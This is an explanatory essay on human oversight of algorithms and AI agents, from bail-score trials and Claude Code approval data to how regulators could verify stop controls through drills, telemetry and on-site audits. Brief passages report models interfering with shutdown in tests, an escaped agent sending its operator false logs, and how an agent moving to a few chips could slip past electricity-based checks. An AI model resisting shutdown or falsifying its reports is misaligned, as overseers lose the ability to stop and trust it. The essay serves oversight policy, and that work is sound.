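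In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge an algorithm's score in a random half of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of the cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Without seeing the score, the judge departed from its recommendation about 30% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions more accurate.

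Using the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Using Llama 3, a language model far weaker than current ones, would also have led to worse decisions. In Dane County, then, the power to overrule the score protected defendants, but the score added little.

In a larger trial in Utah, by contrast, judges who disagreed with the score tended to be stricter than it recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases from that trial. Its figures imply that when the score recommended release, judges imposed bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the score and about 72% if they had. The judges worked from paper files without a hearing, so they had little information about the defendant beyond what was on file.

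The raw figures cannot show that the Utah judges were too harsh, because nobody knows how a defendant who received bail would have behaved without it. The two trials do show that the same right to override can make a system more lenient in one place and harsher in another, depending on who holds it.

### Programmers and their agents

People who supervise AI agents face far more requests for approval than any judge. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch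 of work by the agent.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether users stopped the agent at the right moments. Much of the interrupting was ordinary steering. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had frozen or was doing too much.

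The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. This helps only if the agent asks at the right time, and it will not ask when it is confidently wrong.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Both figures are estimates, because Claude classified the actions. If the 0.8% rate applied to the retailer whose 20 agents take 57,600 actions a day, it would have about 460 irreversible actions to approve daily. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take just under four hours.

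Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

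An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the check blocked. Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The change probably made the product safer while giving people less say over individual actions.

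### Why oversight fails and what helps

Some overseers have too little time to intervene. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nobody can respond that quickly, so the problem has to be fixed in the car's design.

When people lack time because they receive too many requests, it may help to ask them less often and about larger matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan only because they want something else, but they evidently read it. Reviewing a plan will not catch a dangerous step that the agent adds later, so plan review works best alongside limits on what the agent can do.

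Other overseers lack information. The usual remedy is to have the system explain its output, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In other experiments, showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. The recruiters and lenders in the Commission's study could see how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade but still followed the discriminatory program.

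Overseers seem more useful when they have information that the system lacks. A recruiter who has met an applicant can correct a ranking based only on a CV. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, participants asked for guidance on when to override the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Guidance is easy to provide, but feedback is harder because an employer rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

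Training is the obvious answer when the cause is lack of skill. The best sign that it works is the difference between cadets (8.3%) and the public (18.2%), but the researchers did not assign anyone to training at random, and cadets differ from other students in ways that the adjustment may have missed. Green reports that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. A short course could even backfire, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI relied on it more than those with none. But their survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

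An overseer can also form her own view before she sees the output. Green considers this promising because experiments have found that it improves joint decisions. But everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, and the public still followed wrong advice in roughly one case in five or six. Committing to an answer may also make people cling to it, which could be one reason they rejected so much correct advice.

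People become less careful after long experience with a reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is an argument for planting errors in some files and telling reviewers that they are there. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but neither it nor the mammography study tested whether planting errors improves attention. An employer that plants errors must make sure the planted decisions never take effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that the testers saw.

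Incentives can keep an overseer from exercising control even when she has time, information and skill. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A programmer who refuses a command delays her own work, so she has a reason to approve it. A judge may feel the opposite pressure, to overrule the system and jail a defendant, because the public hears about a released defendant who commits a crime but not about one who sat in jail for no reason. That pressure could help explain the bail decisions in Utah.

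Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may discourage overseers from disagreeing with the system, as may the Chinese courts' alerts about unusual judgments. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of cases in which the overseer agreed. The effect of such rules is uncertain, and Green lists the requirement to justify overrides among the measures that need evaluation.

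### When overrides lower accuracy

All of these remedies aim to make people better at overriding. But if a system is more accurate than the person overseeing it, the right to override may do more harm than good. A study of American judges, cited in a 2023 policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, provides some evidence for this. It found that judges could have jailed considerably fewer people, with no loss of public safety, by following an algorithm's recommendations. In war, a mistaken override can be catastrophic. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

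A bank's loan software shows when the objection holds. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, each either right or wrong, and a loan officer reviews them all. She corrects 40% of the software's mistakes but also wrongly reverses 5% of its correct decisions. Whether she improves the result depends on how good the software is:

| Software's accuracy | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Accuracy after review |
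|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 84.0% |
| 90% | 40 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 89.5% |
| 98% | 8 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.9% |

The officer is equally skilled in every row. She does harm in the last two because the software makes few mistakes for her to correct and many correct decisions for her to spoil. If the software's accuracy is *a*, and she corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and spoils a share *w* of its correct decisions, the accuracy after review is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*w* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). Her ratio is 40 to 5, or 8, so she improves any software that is less than about 89% accurate. To improve the 98% software, she would have to spoil fewer than about one in 120 correct decisions. This may be even harder in practice, because the mistakes that good software makes may be the hardest to spot.

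*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experimental studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. As systems improve, more tasks will presumably fall into the second group.

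Instead of abolishing overrides, a bank with good software could limit them to cases where the officer is likely to know better. Suppose the software that is 98% accurate marks 50 applications as unusual, and these contain 10 of its 20 mistakes. If the officer reviews only those 50 and is as skilled as before, she corrects four mistakes and reverses two correct decisions, which raises accuracy to 98.2%.

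Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although people often consider some mistakes worse than others. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad someone would have to consider unnecessary bail to prefer the Wisconsin judge to the score. If the concern is missed court dates, the judge is preferable once an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. If the concern is violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Which system is better therefore depends partly on a moral judgement about how bad each mistake is.

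Some decisions have no agreed right answer to measure an overseer against. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that an overseer who protects job applicants' fundamental rights must apply EU discrimination law and is not bound by the software provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have usually judged discrimination in context, so two careful recruiters might disagree about the same ranking, and it would be hard to prove that either had deferred too much to the software.

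The case against overrides is also weaker when applied to stopping a system. The table assumes that the software's accuracy is stable. Suppose that after the faulty update, which made the bank's software misread applications from one district, the software gets 60 out of 100 wrong. The same officer would now correct 24 mistakes and spoil two correct decisions, which raises accuracy from 40% to 62%. Halting the software would prevent all 60 mistakes, provided that the officers who take over can judge the applications properly. She has to see that the mistakes have a common cause to know that she should halt it, and she would see this sooner from a daily count of refusals by district than from reading the files one at a time.

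## How a regulator could verify that people are in control

Suppose a bank tells its regulator that a loan officer reviews every refusal and can halt the software at any time. The bank may promise both in its written policy even if the officer has never opened a file and the stop control has not worked since the last update. *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026), by two lawyers at the American firm Jones Walker, examines the statement, found in many company policies, that AI outputs "shall be subject to human review". This wording doesn't specify who the reviewer is, what she sees, how much time she has or whether she can reject an output without penalty.

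Auditors have long distinguished between a control's design, its implementation and its effectiveness in operation. Similarly, a regulator checking whether people can override or stop an AI system has to establish that the control exists, that it works under real conditions, and that people would use it in time. Documents are useful mainly for showing that the control exists.

### Whether the control exists

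A company can give a regulator a manual, a screenshot of the stop button and a statement signed by an executive. The signature makes lying riskier, but the executive may honestly repeat what her engineers told her, even if it is wrong. Knight Capital could truthfully have listed its $2 million limit among its controls, even though nothing connected the limit to the orders.

An on-site inspector can ask the loan officer to reverse a refusal and then check whether the applicant's record has changed. The software's permission records show whether her account can do this alone or needs a manager's approval. For a frontier model, the inspector also needs a list of everywhere the model runs, because a control that shuts down the public service may not stop the copies that the developer's own researchers use.

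A company can defeat an inspection by preparing for it. A bank, for example, could give the officer the necessary permission just before the inspection and withdraw it afterwards. Dated records of every change to the software's settings would expose this, provided the bank cannot edit them.

### Whether it works under real conditions

The obvious way to test a stop control is to use it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants have standardised systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. They want policymakers to ask how anyone will verify that a shutdown of an AI system has worked.

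A useful drill times each stage separately. Suppose a developer's staff take 4 minutes to notice an alarm, 19 to find someone with the authority to act, 2 to close access to the model and 11 to confirm that the last copy has stopped. The developer could truthfully advertise a two-minute shutdown, even though the public would have waited 36 minutes for the whole process to finish.

A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a control is reliable. If a developer runs one a month for a year and all 12 succeed, the control could still have a failure rate as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that figure below 1% would take about 300 successful drills in a row. These figures also hold only if the system stays the same, and developers update their systems often. Engineers therefore also need to test the parts of the control separately, which is cheaper, and repeat the tests after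 each major update.

Realistic shutdown drills interrupt the service for customers, so a developer would rather hold them early on a Sunday morning, on a spare copy that nobody uses. Such a drill would reveal little about how a shutdown would go on a weekday afternoon. The regulator could instead choose a busy hour and have the developer halt a random 2% of its servers, and require a full shutdown once a year after warning hospitals and other critical users. The partial drills would miss faults that appear only when all the servers stop at once.

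Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, and test results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Between drills, a regulator could use telemetry, the data that a system automatically sends about its own operation. This data could show how many requests a model is answering, which accounts are active and whether traffic fell to zero after an order. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, but many of the techniques are new, and researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. Telemetry also comes from the system under examination, so it could be false. In the white paper by Colgan and colleagues, the escaped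 agent sends its operator false logs.

The regulator can compare the developer's telemetry with records that the model cannot alter, such as the building's electricity meter or the network carrier's traffic data. If the developer's logs show that 20,000 chips have shut down, the building's electricity use should fall sharply within minutes. This check would catch a large model that kept running but not an agent that had moved to eight of those chips, because they would account for only 0.04% of the load.

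### Whether people would use it in time

Companies can easily report how often their reviewers override the software, and a regulator might take a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. But suppose three banks each make 10,000 automated decisions, and reviewers at each bank override 100 of them, or 1%.

| Bank | Software's mistakes | Mistakes corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions after review |
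|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent software, careful reviewers | 100 | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Weak software, inattentive reviewers | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 910 |
| Weak software, reviewers who override at random | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 1,080 |

A regulator cannot tell these banks apart by the override rate alone. If *a* is again the software's accuracy, *c* the share of its mistakes that are corrected and *w* the share of its correct decisions that are spoiled, the override rate is *r* = (1 − *a*)*c* + *aw*. The regulator knows only *r*, and many combinations of *a*, *c* and *w* give a rate of 1%.

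The bank can test its reviewers by adding files to their queue for which the correct decision is already known. Files with planted errors measure *c*, the share of errors the reviewers catch, and files with correct decisions measure *w*, the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. With these and the override rate *r*, the regulator can estimate the software's accuracy as *a* = (*c* − *r*)/(*c* − *w*). Suppose the override rate is 1% and the reviewers overturn almost no correct decisions. If they catch 95% of the planted errors, this implies that the software is about 99% accurate. If they catch only 9.5%, it implies that the software is about 90% accurate and makes ten times as many mistakes.

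If the planted errors are easier to spot than real mistakes, both the reviewers and the software will look better than they are. The sample must also be large. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a true detection rate between about 68% and 99%, while catching 180 of 200 narrows the range to between 85% and 94%. At three minutes per file, 200 planted errors take reviewers ten hours. Some should appear late in a shift, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen 50 requests.

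Logs can help explain the override rate, for example by recording which documents a reviewer opened and for how long. But Loring and Baptista caution that an approval record may prove that someone approved a result without showing what information she had or why she accepted it. They also recommend reviewing a control's whole record over a period, including exceptions, because a single well-documented case proves only that the control worked once.

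Planted errors test whether staff override single decisions. To find out whether staff would stop the whole system, the regulator could run an exercise in which the bank's monitoring screen shows refusals in one district suddenly tripling, and time how long it takes someone to halt the software. Employees who guess that it is an exercise may be more willing to halt the software than they would be in a real incident, because a mistaken halt would have no consequences for them.

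A regulator could also examine the record of past halts. If nobody has pressed the stop button in three years, the software may have worked well, or staff may be afraid to press the button. A few unnecessary halts would suggest that staff feel free to use it, especially if the employees responsible kept their jobs. Loring and Baptista similarly think that authority depends on incentives as well as formal permission.

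### What California's disclosure law covers

Few laws require evidence of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' own disclosures. Its full requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those that arise when a model used inside the company gets around oversight. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

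Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, developers normally send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

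These disclosures may not even show that a stop control exists. A developer must describe how it responds to critical incidents, but it could do so without mentioning a shutdown. It also might not have to report that a stop control had failed. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, that can count without causing harm, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. If a software fault disabled the stop control for an hour and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it.

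The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, which would let an investigator compare the two versions.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, though several violations would add up. According to an analysis for the state assembly, *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent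 audits starting in 2030, and set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company can therefore comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against adopting the law nationally, but its description fits the text. Because the state depends on whistleblowers, legislators' decision to remove contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections is more serious.

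*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assesses the law more favourably. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safeguards and lets government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, the state has little means of testing the claims it receives.

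### Auditors inside laboratories

Auditors working inside the laboratories could run the drills and see the settings that a written framework leaves out. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom asked officials, in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), to assess whether all large frontier developers should have to host independent verification organisations on site for periodic audits. He also asked them to consider independent checks of the documents that developers file, and a kill switch whose effectiveness such an organisation would verify "on an ongoing basis".

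The recommendations that followed in November include independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. A demonstration is better evidence than a written description, though its value depends on who chooses the time and the conditions. The recommendations would also restore whistleblower protection to contractors and extend it to former employees.

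None of this is law yet, and the auditors are not ready. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), a statute on certifying verification organisations, took its final form on 9 September, and the executive order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants.

An auditor on site can choose an inconvenient hour for a drill, question the engineer on duty and notice that a control described in March is gone by June. But auditors who spend years in one laboratory may come to see its problems as normal, and those paid by the laboratory have a reason not to upset it. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reports. Under the November recommendations, the state would license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. The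 recommendations also suggest that state officials might assign the evaluations, so that a company could not choose a lenient auditor.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Experts on these systems move between the companies, research groups and government. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives SB 53 reports. These moves do not mean that any of them is biased, but a regulator will struggle to find experts who have never worked for a laboratory and never hope to. The shortage could spread, since California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026).

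Industry representatives object that on-site auditors could endanger companies' intellectual property and that constant review could slow development (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The first concern is reasonable, because an auditor who sees several competitors' designs is an attractive target for spies. However, to test a stop control, the auditor needs to see who can issue the command, what it disconnects and how long this takes, and does not need access to the model's weights or training methods.

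### Federal, European and Chinese provisions

The audit clause in the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would apply only after the Department of Homeland Security had ordered a shutdown. An audit could then reveal that a company had secretly kept a model running. But the department could not use the audit to check beforehand whether the company was able to stop the model, so it might not discover a problem until an emergency. To fill this gap, the department could require regular shutdown drills in the rules it would write under the bill.

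The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, touches on both whether a control works and whether people would use it. Until the standard is final, an inspector enforcing Article 14 of the AI Act will have no agreed European test for the stop control on recruitment software.

An official has outlined an evaluation system for China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The outline is clearer about who might do the testing than about what would count as a pass.

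Britain is at an earlier stage. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) describes plans to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it is not seeking to impose requirements.

### Verification across borders

An agreement between states on human control would be much harder to verify than a national law, because an inspector may be working for a rival army. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons included no way to check compliance, and neither government is likely to let the other examine how it would launch its missiles.

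Older arms control treaties allowed intrusive checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They didn't need to learn how everything inside worked, because a missile is a large object that has to leave through a gate. Human control of a weapon, however, may depend on a software setting. An army could show inspectors a drone that waits for approval before each attack, then change the setting after they left.

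States could still verify some parts of such an agreement. They could demonstrate a weapon's abort function to foreign observers on a test range. This would be good evidence that the function exists and some evidence that it works, though not that it works under enemy jamming. It would reveal almost nothing about whether an operator watching forty munitions would use it in time, which depends on training, orders and workload.

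Records of attacks could help verify that people are in control without immediately revealing secrets. After each strike, an army could store its log of who approved what and give the other side a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. If a dispute arose, the army could disclose that one log, and the other side could confirm that nobody had altered it since the strike. The method cannot prove that the original log was truthful, and an army could refuse to disclose it.

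Commercial AI models are easier to check from abroad because they have foreign customers. If an American developer announced a shutdown drill for noon, a regulator in Brussels or Beijing could check whether the service stopped responding, if it was available there. The regulator could not tell whether copies inside the company had also stopped. A government can download an open-weight model and test it, but the test would not show who could halt copies elsewhere.

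More ambitious schemes would let one country's auditors certify a developer on behalf of other countries. Allies might accept this, particularly if they agreed on how to conduct a drill and what to record. The Carnegie report predicts that many governments will want assurance that models were suitably tested before release, and will want to be told of serious harm within their borders. China and the United States seem unlikely to trust each other's auditors, but they could use the same test methods and exchange results, so that each would at least know what the other claimed to have measured.

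### The value of partial verification

Even if a regulator cannot establish whether people would act in time, the other checks are still worth doing because the worst failures are the easiest to find. Suppose an inspector picks 50 of the bank's refusals at random and checks whether the reviewer opened each file. If the reviewer skipped 10% of all files, the inspector has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer skipped only 1%, the chance falls to about 40%. A small sample would easily expose batch denials like those ProPublica described at Cigna, but it might miss an otherwise diligent reviewer's occasional lapse.

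Inspections also deter violations at companies that nobody inspects, if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year by employing too few reviewers and has a one in ten chance each year of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $20 million to outweigh the saving on average. With a $1 million fine, the company would still save money even if the regulator caught it every year. Better inspection would therefore add little to a law such as SB 53 unless the penalties rose or the company feared for its reputation.

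The main danger is that a company presents a narrow check as proof of control. A bank whose stop button passed inspection could cite that result when asked whether its officers read the files. Regulators can limit this by publishing what they tested, when, and on which version of the system. A certificate might then record that staff halted the loan software in six minutes during an unannounced drill in March, and that nobody has yet tested how many of the software's mistakes the staff catch.
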